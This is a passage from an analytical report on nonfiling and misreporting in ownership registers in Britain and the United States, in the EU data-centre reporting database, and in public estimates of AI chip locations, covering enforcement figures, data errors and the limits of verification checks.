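Almost all recent overseas buyers have registered, because an overseas company now needs a registration number before it can buy property. The conveyancer, the lawyer who handles the purchase, is likely to mention this requirement. A lender is likely to insist on registration, since an unregistered company cannot sell its property and the loan would be poorly secured. Conveyancers and lenders therefore do most of the enforcement, at no cost to Companies House.

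The remaining 1% or 2% are probably mostly matching errors, since buying without a registration should be impossible. The older entries presumably contain at least as many errors, because those companies have had longer to change their names.

However, neither the conveyancer nor the lender needs the filing to be true. A company that falsely claims to have no owner gets the same kind of number as one that names a real person, and its purchase goes through just as easily. The Land Registry's restrictions on companies that owned land before the register opened work similarly. They prevent an unregistered company from selling its land, mortgaging it or granting certain leases on it. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *The Register of Overseas Entities* explains that, as worded, the restrictions stop applying once the company registers.

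These restrictions also have little effect on an owner who has no plans to sell or borrow. An owner who wants to sell may be able to sell the company instead of the land. Tax Policy Associates notes that expensive property is often sold this way, without a transfer in the land records.

The restrictions may even make the older figure look worse over time. Suppose 1,000 older entries include 90 from unregistered companies. If the registered companies sell a fifth of their 910 and the unregistered ones can sell none, the unregistered share rises from 9% to 11% without any new breach of the law. The gap between 9% and 1% therefore exists partly because unregistered companies could not sell and leave the list, although it is much too large for that to be the main explanation.

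The table shows a rise in companies naming no owner, but not in doubtful filings as a whole. The three doubtful groups together make up 36% of the older entries and 35% of those for 2025, and the share with a disclosed owner is higher for recent purchases. But nearly all the entries with a hidden owner now belong to companies that registered, compared with four-fifths before.

### Four hundred and forty-five penalties

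Companies House can fine a company for not registering, and bases the amount on the value of its property. By March 2025 it had sent 4,800 warnings and issued penalties to 444 companies. It then paused new penalties because the addresses it held were often inaccurate, according to its *Second progress report on the implementation and operation*. Some of the companies might no longer exist, and others might have registered under a new name. Matching errors, which also affect researchers' work, can therefore lead officials to fine the wrong company.

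A year later the total was 445 penalties, worth £23 million, according to Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026). Companies House had reversed, waived or written off 144 of them, some because they should not have been issued and others because the company had since registered or dissolved. Scottish Financial News' *Register Of Overseas Entities* reported that the authorities had collected only 14 of the first 444, or 3%.

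Officials describe the register more favourably. Companies House's *How the Register of Overseas Entities helps to tackle economic crime* (2026), a blog post from June, says that people who own property through an overseas entity "can no longer remain hidden" and that enforcement is robust. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the think tank's figures from January, and the second with a single additional penalty in a year. The post also calls the link between registration and property transactions a preventative barrier, which fairly describes its effect on nonfiling. In a December 2025 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Companies* (2025), a minister more candidly acknowledged that fines on overseas companies are difficult to enforce and said that the government would review the register in 2027.

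The government slightly narrowed one of the gaps in the law in August 2025, when it began letting members of the public apply for the trust details that Companies House holds. By the end of March 2026, Companies House had received 27 applications and approved eight. Applicants usually need to know the name of the trust, which Tax Policy Associates says people outside the trust rarely know.

### Why more buyers name no owner

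Tax Policy Associates suggests that weak enforcement has emboldened people to make false statements. This is plausible, since a buyer who wants secrecy now has to file something. Claiming to have no owner is simple and gets little checking, and the lack of fines would give the buyer little reason to worry.

The timing does not fit this explanation well. The share naming no owner was 12% for purchases in 2023 and 11% for 2024, then jumped to 19% for 2025. The published penalties were for failing to register or to update a filing, so there was no crackdown on false ownership claims to ease off in 2025. Advisers may have taken a couple of years to notice that nobody was checking, but that would more likely have produced a gradual rise.

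The jump also involves few entries. The published percentages imply about 1,580 entries for 2025, of which 304 named no owner. At the 2024 rate, about 180 would have named no owner. A few bulk purchases could account for the extra 124 or so, since the study counts every entry separately and some investors have many. The American firm Blackstone, for example, has over 1,000 entries, although it names its chief executive as the owner.

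The mix of buyers may have changed too. The percentages imply about 4,200 entries for 2024, so the number fell by more than half in a year. If private buyers dropped out faster than pension funds and other institutions, the share of entries with no owner to name would rise even if everyone filed honestly. For example, 1 Poultry, a landmark in the City of London, was sold in 2025 for £110 million, reportedly to a group of Korean institutional investors. The think tank itself thinks it is probably correct that the register lists no individual as their owner.

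The trustee-only share is ten points lower for 2025 purchases than for older ones, and the no-owner share is ten points higher. Companies relabelling themselves probably doesn't explain both changes, because the trustee-only share had already fallen to 12% for 2024, a year before the no-owner share jumped.

The bulk-purchase and buyer-mix explanations are at least as good as the think tank's, and a single year's figure is not enough to choose between them. Counting each buyer once would show whether a few large purchases caused the jump. Testing whether the statements are false would require taking a random sample of the companies that claim to have no owner and demanding each one's list of shareholders. Advani and colleagues recommended random checks of this kind in 2023, modelled on tax audits. Companies House now has a legal power to demand such information, but its guidance, *Register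 of Overseas Entities*, said in January 2026 that it had not yet used the power on this register.

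## Owner reports from domestic companies in the United States and Britain

Researchers needed two lists to find the overseas companies that had not registered, but one is enough to find British companies that have not named their owners. A British company does not exist until Companies House registers it, so its number and address are already on the register. American companies also come into existence by registering, but each state keeps its own records, so when the federal government tried to collect owners' names, it had no national list of the companies that had to supply them.

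### Thirty-two million companies, more or less

Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 and assigned the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, to collect the names. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022), the rule that put the law into effect, required a company to report its beneficial owners and the people who had filed the papers to create it. FinCEN estimated that roughly 32 million companies had to report, according to *FinCEN Guts Corporate Transparency Act* (2025), a legal commentary. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting* gives 33 million, presumably the same estimate rounded up instead of down.

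To make an estimate like this, analysts take the states' counts of registered companies, add the growth they expect before the duty begins, and subtract the companies they think are exempt. Suppose the states list 27 million companies, and the analysts assume that the total will grow 7% a year for four years and that a tenth of the resulting companies will be exempt. They would then expect about 32 million companies to file. If growth is really 4% a year, only about 28 million have to file, and more than three million of the companies that seem to be missing never existed.

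The state counts also have problems. A company formed in Delaware that also does business in Texas may be in both states' records, and some companies stop trading without ever dissolving. Exemptions are even harder to count. The law exempted banks, for example, and companies with more than 20 full-time employees and over $5 million in sales. A company that decided it was exempt didn't have to tell FinCEN, so the filings didn't show whether a missing company was exempt or breaking the law.

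Subtracting the number of reports received from the estimated total of 32 million could overstate how many companies broke the rules. If FinCEN had received 16 million reports by March 2025, when it exempted domestic companies, half the estimated total would be missing, but many of the absent companies might never have missed a deadline that was in force. Companies that existed before 2024 originally had until 1 January 2025 to report. National Law Review's *The End of the Corporate Transparency Act Regime for Domestic Companies* describes a series of court injunctions and stays around that time, and FinCEN itself temporarily suspended the requirements, according to the accounting firm BDO's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Relieves U.S. Companies of Beneficial Ownership Reporting Obligations*. An owner who waited for the courts to decide before filing may have been obeying the law.

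Companies formed in 2024 would give a clearer reporting rate. They had only 90 days to report, so the deadline for those formed by the end of August passed before a court first blocked the rule nationwide that December. An analyst with access to the reports could match them against state records of new companies and remove the exempt companies.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August that FinCEN would delete the information that Americans had already reported. Without it, nobody could later work out who had failed to file or check whether those who filed had told the truth.

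The exemption cut the number of companies required to report from about 32 million to just under 12,000, or roughly one in 2,700. Those still covered are foreign companies registered to do business in the United States, and FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026) lets even them leave out their American owners. In the legal sense, almost the whole coverage gap disappeared, although no additional companies filed. The gap could return because several state attorneys general are challenging the rule in court. If they win, domestic companies may have to report again, according to the law firm Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

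### A million blank entries in Britain

Since 2016, British companies and limited liability partnerships have had to name their "people with significant control", the British legal term for beneficial owners. A company with nobody to name must file a statement saying so. Anyone can download a daily copy of the filings from Companies House's *People with significant control (PSC)*, so outsiders can count missing filings.

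In 2018, the campaign group Global Witness found that almost 3.6 million companies, or 87%, had named at least one owner, and more than 335,000 had declared that they had none. Those figures imply a total of about 4.1 million companies, of which about 200,000, or 5%, had done neither. This is a reasonable first estimate of nonfiling, although some of the 200,000 may have filed a statement that they were still trying to identify their owners.

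A more recent count is larger but harder to interpret. Jofre and Knobel (2025), in *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register*, used data from June 2024 and found no owner record for 1,114,708 of 6.1 million entities, or 18%. They point out that this group includes entities that broke the law, entities with data-entry errors, and companies that lawfully have nobody to name. If 8% of companies still claimed to have no owner, as in 2018, those claims would account for about half a million of the missing records and leave about 600,000.

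Even the 6.1 million may be too high. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) equates 983,000 official letters to almost a fifth of all registered companies, which implies a register of little more than five million. Some of the 6.1 million entities may therefore never have had to file. The daily data could resolve much of this uncertainty by distinguishing companies that reported having no owner from those that filed no statement.

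Outsiders can also count companies that name an owner the rules don't allow. A British company may name a living person, another British company whose own owners are on the register, or a company listed on a stock exchange. It usually may not name an unlisted foreign company, because the public would then have to look abroad for the real owner. Tax Policy Associates' *50,000 UK companies are unlawfully hiding their true owners* (2025) found about 50,000 British companies that had named one.

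The think tank first counted 65,000 companies, then removed 15,000 after finding better ways to exclude those that were probably complying. Some mistakes remain. The software treats some British owners as foreign because of typing errors such as "Enlgand", and the total also seems to include dissolved companies and entries that companies have since ended, in some cases to correct a wrong filing. The think tank still believes that the vast majority broke the law, which seems plausible, but a company can break the law without trying to hide its owner. A company secretary who commented on the study had met many foreign parent companies, and their advisers, who didn't know the rule. Companies House's system accepts the forbidden entry without a warning.

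Earlier counts by Global Witness, which Tax Research UK's *The UK is still failing to enforce company law* (2019) reproduces, cover some odder filings:

| What the company's entry shows | Companies | Date | Is it against the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No owner record | 1,114,708 | 2024 | In some cases |
| A statement that there is no owner | Over 335,000 | 2018 | Only if there is someone to name |
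| A foreign company as owner | About 50,000 | 2025 | Usually |
| An owner who controls over 100 companies | 6,711 | 2019 | Not in itself |
| A company that appears to control itself | 487 | 2019 | Very probably |

The rows overlap and come from different years, so their sum is not the number of offenders. The 2019 count of companies naming a foreign owner was only 8,872, but it probably used a narrower test, so the difference is weak evidence of a rise.

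### Two and a half million unverified roles

Until recently Companies House did not check that the people named in filings existed, and the register listed some directors under names such as Donald Duck. Since 18 November 2025, directors and owners have had to prove their identity, for instance with a passport. Companies House phased in the requirement over 12 months for people already on the register.

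Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) puts compliance at around 90% of live companies after one year. ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) gives a more exact figure of 88.1% for 11 November 2026. People had verified their identity for 12.18 million roles, which was 85.55% of those due by then and 82.94% of all roles on the register. That left about 2.5 million roles unverified, of which about 2.1 million were overdue.

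A role is one person's position in one company, so there are fewer people than roles. According to PQ Magazine's *Identity verification rollout*, Companies House expected six to seven million people to need the check, or roughly one for every two roles.

Owners have been slower than directors to verify their identities. At the end of June 2026, 55% of directors had reported a verified identity but only 42% of owners, according to *Companies House identity verification* (2026) by the accountants PKF Francis Clark. By November, 4.54 million owner roles had been verified. In *Companies*, McDougall (2026), a business minister, told Parliament that there were 6.54 million owner roles in March 2025. If that total has not changed much, about 69% of owner roles had been verified by November, compared with about 92% of other roles, and owners accounted for about two million of the 2.5 million unverified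 roles. The share for owners is probably a little too low, because the 6.54 million includes owners that are themselves companies and so have no personal identity to verify.

Most of these owners are probably not trying to hide their identity. A company can't file its annual confirmation statement until all its directors have verified their identity, but many owners have a separate deadline up to 14 days after the statement is due. A director who also owns the company must enter his personal code a second time, a step that is easy to overlook, according to *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance* by the accountants' institute ICAEW. If he misses it, he can still count as an unverified owner even though he has already verified his identity.

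Identity checks can also turn false filings into late ones. A company with an invented director that used to file on time now can't file unless somebody forges the director's documents, so it shows up as late. The software firm Shareflo looked for such companies among about three million private companies, according to *Kalle Anka i styrelsen* on the Swedish news site Realtid. On 1 September 2026 it found 56,710 whose confirmation statements were between one and twelve months late, 139% more than a year earlier. By 19 September just under 39,000 were still late. Shareflo set aside 5,321 whose directors had verified themselves for other companies, which left 33,675 with no such sign that their directors were real.

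Shareflo thinks that some of these directors are not who they claim to be. This is probably true, but 33,675 is a bad estimate of how many. Nearly a third of the late companies had dropped off the list in under three weeks, so many directors were evidently just slow. About 23,700 companies had been just as late in September 2025, before the checks existed. The estimate could also be too low, because Shareflo would miss any false director with a good enough forgery. All of this concerns directors, who may or may not be the owners.

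### Counting lies

Companies House can publish a nonfiling rate by counting the missing filings in its own records, but it would have to know who really owns each company to publish a rate of false owner reports. The evidence of ownership may be in a private agreement that it has never seen.

Finance Uncovered's *There is a serious loophole in the 'beneficial owner' register* describes Lemixton Solutions, a company that journalists investigated over Uzbek state contracts worth millions of dollars. The contracts appeared to be missing from its accounts. According to its filings, a 71-year-old woman in Kent had set it up with £100 of share capital and was its only director, shareholder and owner. Thousands of honest one-person businesses have filings that look the same. An identity check could confirm her name and address but would not show who received the money.

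The official error figures have the same limit. The checks led to 75,000 corrections of personal details and found 14,000 wrong addresses for owners, equal to about 0.3% of the owner roles verified so far. This low rate does not measure how many filings name the wrong owner, because someone who lends her name to a hidden owner can give her real address.

Some filings are obviously false. Jofre and Knobel found a company with 41 owners who had each declared between 25% and 50% of the votes, a total of at least 1,025%. Its name suggests it is a residents' company that manages a block of flats. If each resident had an equal vote, the correct answer was probably that nobody had significant control. Software could easily reject such an entry, but it would catch confused residents more often than money launderers, who presumably avoid such errors.

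Analysts therefore look for *red flags*, features that make a filing suspicious without proving it false. One person in Jofre and Knobel's data is the declared owner of 1,296 entities, and earlier investigations had linked that person to a firm that sells ready-made companies. Global Witness' *UK faces serious corruption and money laundering risks* counted 228,295 companies at mailbox addresses and 2,083 owners the authorities had banned from being directors. The group notes that these features are not in themselves evidence of wrongdoing.

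The number of companies with red flags can't be used as a count of companies that report false owners, even if the flags work well. Suppose a register has five million companies, and 100,000 of them have a red flag. If 20% of the flagged companies and 1% of the rest report false owners, that makes 20,000 flagged companies and 49,000 unflagged ones. The flags would miss most of the companies that report false owners, even though flagged companies are twenty times as likely to do so.

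Comparing the register with bank records gives better evidence of false filings, because banks have to ask their business customers who owns them. If a company names one owner to its bank and another to Companies House, at least one answer is wrong. But Jofre and Knobel warn that coordinated, consistent falsehoods can pass such checks. If an owner gives the same false name to both, the records will match, so the share of mismatches is only a lower limit on the share of false filings. Even that limit is rough, because some mismatches will be out-of-date records.

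Leaked files from an offshore law firm may contain private agreements that name a company's real owner and that a bank may never have seen. But they are a poor basis for estimating a national rate of false filings, because people who pay an offshore firm for secrecy are not typical company owners. If 30 of 100 companies in a leak had filed false owners, that would not show that 30% of companies on the British register had done the same.

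A random audit, like the one researchers proposed for the overseas register, is the only one of these methods that could produce a rate for the whole register. If inspectors checked 2,000 companies and found false owners at 40, the rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 2.6%. On a register of five million, that is between 70,000 and 130,000 companies. But if inspectors recognise only half of the false owners in the sample, the true rate is twice as high, and they are most likely to miss the most sophisticated arrangements.

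Officials have tended to enforce rules whose breach is easy to prove, such as the deadline for filing a statement. ABC Money reports 131 convictions for failing to file confirmation statements where unverified identity made the offence worse. The extra fines totalled £32,745, or about £250 each. By contrast, Tax Policy Associates found that prosecutions for breaking the ownership rules fell from 43 in 2016 to none in 2022.

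### Businesses on neither list

Both countries' rules apply mainly to entities that people create by filing papers with the government. In either country, two plumbers who agree to share their profits have formed a partnership, even if they file nothing. A family can usually create a trust with a private document. The British ownership register covers companies, limited liability partnerships and a rare type of European company, so it includes neither the plumbers' partnership nor the trust itself. The original American rule also left out most such arrangements.

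These exemptions are lawful, and they are harder to measure than nonfiling by companies because there is no complete reference list. Tax offices know about many partnerships and trusts through their returns, but outsiders usually can't see those records. Ordinary partnerships probably matter little to anyone looking for hidden wealth, because the partners are personally liable for the firm's debts, which makes a partnership an awkward place to hide. Trusts are a more serious omission, as the overseas owners of British land have already shown.

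## The EU database of data centres: who reported in the first round

Data centres are buildings that house computer servers and the equipment to power and cool them. When the European Union first required large data centres to report in 2024, no member state could give a full count of those on its territory, even though they should be easier to find than shell companies because they take up land and use a lot of electricity. Operators reported on 770 sites, about 35% of an estimated 2,199. That percentage is uncertain because nobody knows how many of the 2,199 had to report, and many of the reports contain errors.

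### Half a megawatt

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in September 2023, requires owners and operators of data centres to publish each site's name, owner, location and size, along with figures on its energy and water use. It applies to data centres whose servers and other IT equipment can together draw at least 500 kW. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) lists the figures that operators must also send to a European database, either directly or through a national scheme. The first reports, which covered 2023, were due by 15 September 2024 and later ones by 15 May each year, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*.

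Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt from reporting. Other operators can keep trade secrets out of the public version, but they must still send the information to the Commission through their member state, according to the Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe*. In the first round, operators could leave out their energy and water figures if they gave a reason, so a blank in those columns was not necessarily misreporting.

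Member states can set a lower reporting threshold. Germany's is 300 kW, so a 400 kW data centre has to report in Frankfurt but not in Paris.

### Four in ten reports came from Germany

The consultancy EY and two research institutes analysed the first reports in the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), using data that had arrived by 20 June 2025. Participation varied enormously between countries:

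| | Estimated sites | Sites that reported | Share | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 121 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 131 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 107 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 105 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 155 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 96 |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| All 27 member states | 2,199 | 770 | 35% | 1,429 |

Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia provided no usable data. Estonia did send figures for three sites, but gave ranges instead of exact numbers, so the consultants left them out. Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta had one report each, and Luxembourg had two.

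The six countries with no data accounted for only about 173 of the 1,429 missing sites, and Italy alone had nearly as many. Germany had the best reporting rate but was still missing more than a hundred sites. It also supplied 44% of all the reports. In the rest of the EU, only 25% of the estimated sites reported.

### A directory that operators fill in themselves

The consultants took their estimate of 2,199 mainly from Data Center Map, a commercial directory. Operators voluntarily submit and maintain most of its entries. The consultants used figures from national industry associations and other sources where they could get them. Even so, their report gives two totals for Germany, 456 sites in one place and 529 in another. Germany's reporting rate is 73% with the lower total and 63% with the higher one.

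The directory and the database also don't count quite the same things. As a measure of how many operators obeyed the law, the 35% has errors in both directions:

| Weakness | Likely effect on the 35% |
|---|---|
| The directory includes small sites, many of which may have no duty to report | Too low |
| One report can cover a group of buildings that the directory may list separately | Too low |
| The directory may include sites that opened after 2023 | Too low |
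| The directory focuses on firms that sell data-centre services, so it probably omits many sites that companies run for themselves | Too high |
| About 160 of the 770 reports came from sites that were below 500 kW or gave no power figure | Too high |

The consultants had no source for how many of the 2,199 sites were above 500 kW. Among the sites that reported, 608 were above that threshold by one of their counts and 597 by another. If half of the 2,199 were above it, about 1,100 had to report under the EU rule, and the 608 would be 55% of them. If instead 79% were above it, as among the sites that reported, and the directory omits another 1,000 large sites that banks, universities and other organisations run for themselves, the reporting rate falls to 22%. The 1,000 is a guess, but 29% of the reports came from sites of this kind, so they are clearly not rare.

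The consultants' conclusion describes the 770 data centres that reported as about 35% of those "eligible", but the consultants did not know enough to say that. The 35% is better read as a rough measure of how well the database covers the industry, and it counts a small server hall and a giant campus equally.

### A fifth of the electricity

The missing sites may be larger on average than those that reported. The sites that reported used 14.1 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) of electricity in 2023. All data centres in the EU used about 68 TWh in 2024, according to an International Energy Agency estimate in The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*. The database therefore covers about 21% of the electricity but 35% of the sites. If the 1,429 missing sites used all of the other 54 TWh, they would have used about twice as much electricity on average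 as the sites that reported.

The missing data centres certainly didn't use all of the 54 TWh, because the 68 TWh includes server rooms below the threshold and sites that the directory omits. Consumption may also have grown between 2023 and 2024, and some operators may have under-reported. If such factors account for about half of the 54 TWh, the missing sites are roughly as large as the ones that reported. The missing sites would be only about a fifth as large, like the farms missing from the American census, if such factors explained about nine-tenths of the 54 TWh, which seems too much.

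The consultants argue that a sample of about one in three is still enough to identify trends. It would be enough if the sites that reported were typical, but operators chose whether to comply, and the consultants suspect that the smallest sites that reported are unusually ambitious about saving energy.

### An average of 17 megawatts

The reports that did arrive are easier to check for errors because some of the figures should fit together. The consultants give these averages and medians for all the sites that reported:

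| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Installed IT power | 17,075 kW | 1,287 kW |
| IT energy used in a year | 15,457,020 kWh | 5,378,639 kWh |
| Steady load that this energy implies | 1,764 kW | 614 kW |
| Load as a share of installed power | 10% | 48% |

The third row is the year's energy divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. The medians imply that European data centres leave about half of their equipment's power capacity unused, which is far more believable than the 90% implied by the averages.

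The average power of 17 MW per site is almost certainly wrong, because it implies a total of over 12,000 MW. In an annex, the consultants put the total installed IT power of all the sites at 3,739 MW, or about 5 MW per site, presumably after removing or correcting the worst entries. A few mistakes could explain the difference. If the operator of one 8.6 MW site had entered its power in watts instead of kilowatts, that error alone would have added about 8,600 MW to the total. Such an error would barely change the median, because the site would still count as only one site in the upper half, however high its figure.

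Even the annex probably still contains some odd figures. French sites reported 1,311 MW of installed IT power and German sites only 947 MW, yet the French sites used about half as much electricity. Their average consumption, including cooling, was 21% of their installed IT power, compared with 56% in Germany. It seems more likely that a few French power figures are still wrong than that French data centres are emptier than German ones.

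Reported totals can be inconsistent even if no one has filed a false figure, as in Greece. Greek sites reported 1.78 MW of installed IT power but used enough electricity for a constant load of 4.2 MW. All six sites reported their energy use but only four reported their power, so the two totals cover different sites. Gaps like this may also explain a little of the mismatch between the EU averages, though they could hardly produce a tenfold difference.

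### Checks that a false figure can pass

The consultants classed an entry as valid if the operator had filled in the field and, where zero made no sense, had not entered zero, so even a power figure a thousand times too high counted as valid. The share of valid entries was 93.9% for installed IT power, 96.9% for total energy, 96.3% for IT energy and 90.6% for water. It was lowest for the temperature of waste heat, at 73.2%.

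The consultants also tested whether the figures were plausible. One test required a site's installed power in kilowatts to be no larger than its yearly energy use in kilowatt-hours, and 97.2% of sites passed. This is a very weak test because a site passes if it ran at full power for one hour in the year. A site with the median power of 1,287 kW and the median total energy use of about 8 million kWh would still pass if it mistakenly reported its power in watts, as 1,287,000.

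A better test used *full-load hours*, the number of hours a site would need to run at full power to use its yearly energy. A 1,000 kW site that uses 4.38 million kWh has 4,380 full-load hours, or half a year. The consultants flagged figures that were typically below 50 hours or above 8,760, and 183 sites failed. This test catches the typical confusion of watts and kilowatts, but a half-loaded site could report 80 times its real power and still pass.

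Using several tests together, the consultants judged 76.8% of the sites reliable and flagged 151 as potentially unreliable. Those 151 can't include every site that failed a test, since 183 failed the full-load-hours test alone. The consultants' conclusion that around 80% of the data is accurate and reliable is therefore too generous.

A few sites reported that their IT equipment used more energy than the whole building, which is impossible. Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, one of the two research institutes behind the study, says in Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* that software should flag such cases as soon as someone enters them. The Commission had no automatic checks in its filing system in the first round but plans to add some.

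Such checks would remove many of the blunders but do little to catch a careful lie. An operator that halved all its energy figures would pass every test, because the figures would still be consistent with each other. Catching it would require its meter readings or electricity bills. The known errors look more like carelessness than concealment, since nobody gains by claiming a thousand times too much power, but these tests could hardly have detected careful concealment.

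### Late governments and unknown operators

Governments were to blame for some of the missing reports. Germany and the Netherlands did not send their data on time, and Ireland had trouble setting up a system to collect it. Without the late German and Dutch reports, the total would have been 350 instead of 770, so the nonfiling rate depended heavily on the date of the count. Governments were probably also to blame in the countries with no data at all. In Czechia, for example, the operators of some 50 sites are unlikely to have each decided separately not to report.

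The consultants also blame *colocation*, in which a data centre rents out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. The operator may not know what those servers do, and its contracts may forbid it to share what it knows. This justifies leaving some fields blank, but not failing to report at all. Hinterholzer points out that colocation mainly affects the IT figures, while electricity and water use are easier to obtain. The rules also let colocation operators estimate server capacity in the first two rounds.

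At a workshop, 75% of 71 participants rated reporting to the database as difficult or fairly difficult. In a survey, some operators said they needed less than two hours to report and others more than eight. But the survey covered only operators who had taken part in the scheme, so it is weak evidence about why others stayed out.

Some operators may never have been told about the duty to report. The Commission sent reminders and asked industry associations to pass on invitations, but it had no complete list of operators to contact. EPA has the same problem when it sends reminders to factories.

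The problem may be smaller for data centres, because a few companies own much of the capacity. The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, an industry agreement, has over 80 member companies, which are said to represent 90% of Europe's data-centre capacity. That share is probably too high, especially if it leaves out sites that companies run for themselves. But if it is even roughly right, much of the missing capacity belongs to companies that the Commission could contact directly.

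Operators who worry about secrecy have some reason to. The Commission is supposed to publish only combined figures, but when only one site in a country reports, the country's figures are that site's own. The consultants' annex gives the power, energy and water use of Croatia's only reporting site under the country's name.

### Public labels from 2027

Two more deadlines, in May 2025 and May 2026, have passed since the first round. Hinterholzer expected participation and data quality to improve. In spring 2026, the European Commission's overview of the scheme still listed only one published analysis of the filings, covering the 2024 reports, so there was little evidence of whether either had improved.

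In September 2026 the European Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). Under it, the database would automatically create a public label for each data centre of at least 500 kW by 15 August 2027 and every year after, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres*. The labels would show how efficiently each site uses energy and water, and how much of its energy is renewable. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinise the regulation before it could take effect.

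Public labels for each site should make it easier to detect data centres that fail to report. The first round produced only combined figures, so outsiders could not see which sites were missing. With labels, anyone could check the labelled sites against a commercial directory, much as researchers matched British land records against the ownership register. A customer could also ask a data centre why it had no label.

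The database would calculate the labels from what operators report, so the labels would not make the figures more truthful. They might make misreporting worse by giving operators a reason to exaggerate their performance. The Commission also plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). An operator that expected to fail the standards would have a motive to falsify its report or stop reporting.

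Reports from Germany may show whether operators adjust their figures to meet a legal limit. German law requires existing data centres to reach a *power usage effectiveness* of 1.5 or lower by July 2027. This measure is a site's total electricity use divided by the amount its IT equipment uses, so at 1.5 a site uses half a kilowatt-hour for cooling and other overheads for every kilowatt-hour of computing. German sites between 500 kW and 1 MW reported an average of 1.61 in the first round, so many of them will have to improve. If later reports cluster just below 1.5, with few just above it, some operators have probably adjusted their figures instead of improving their cooling, and inspectors could visit the sites just below the limit first.

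The Commission's draft of March 2026 would also have let smaller data centres and those still under construction report voluntarily, according to Mondaq. If the final rules allow this, the number of reports could rise even if no nonfiler complies. Analysts would have to count the voluntary reports separately to avoid inflating the reporting rate.

### No question about AI chips

Operators report a site's power, floor area, energy, water, waste heat and data traffic, and a general measure of its servers' capacity. The consultants thought this measure may have been too vague to capture the performance of servers built around GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. Operators do not have to report how many AI chips a site contains or which type they are.

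A site's reported IT power limits how many AI chips it could run. If each chip and the equipment around it drew 1.5 kW, a site with 20 MW of IT power could run at most about 13,000. It might also have none and use its electricity for other computing, such as bank records and online shops. Any error in the power figure carries over to the limit, so if the site reported watts as kilowatts, the limit would come out at about 13 million chips.

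The reports are also slow to arrive, because each covers the previous calendar year. A site that opens in January 2027 will probably not have to report until May 2028, when it may have been running AI systems for 16 months. Even if every data centre reported, the database would give only the location and approximate size of buildings that could contain AI chips, so chip counts have to come from other sources, such as manufacturers' sales.

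## Estimates of AI chips and data centres missing from public records

Working out where the world's AI chips are requires comparing an estimated total, based mainly on chipmakers' accounts, with a list of sites pieced together from satellite images, permits and press releases. In early December 2026, the list kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. Most of the rest is probably in ordinary data centres that Epoch AI has not added yet.

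### Companies, buildings and chips

A government could require a register of AI developers, data centres or chips. New York's new law on advanced AI requires developers to register. A list of developers would not show where the chips are, because some of the largest developers rent their chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and get most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

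The EU database lists buildings, and there appears to be no public register of chips. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips at many sites by counting the fans on the cooling equipment, which suggests that no official list is publicly available. A government could still be keeping a confidential register.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that there is also no comprehensive public database of data-centre locations, and that existing directories differ in completeness and accuracy. Where the law doesn't require an owner to register a site, its absence from these directories doesn't mean that the owner failed to file. Estimates of unlocated chips therefore measure how much outsiders know, rather than how many companies have broken a rule.

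### Dividing revenue by price

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI measures computing capacity in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of operations per second. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's total.

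Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it has sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales figures explains how to estimate that number from revenue. Analysts split Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware among chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and then divide each model's share by an estimated price. The result depends heavily on that price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, but 5 million at $25,000.

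Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on this method in late 2025, when he disclosed how many chips the company had shipped outside China:

| Shipments through October 2025 | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million |
| Blackwell chips, the next generation | 2.54 million | 3 million |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million |

The totals differ by only 2%, which is close for an estimate based on revenue. But the model counted too many older chips and too few newer ones, which are much more powerful. If a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, the model's total was about 850,000 H100-equivalents too low, or 7% below Nvidia's figure. Rounding in Huang's numbers could explain some of this shortfall.

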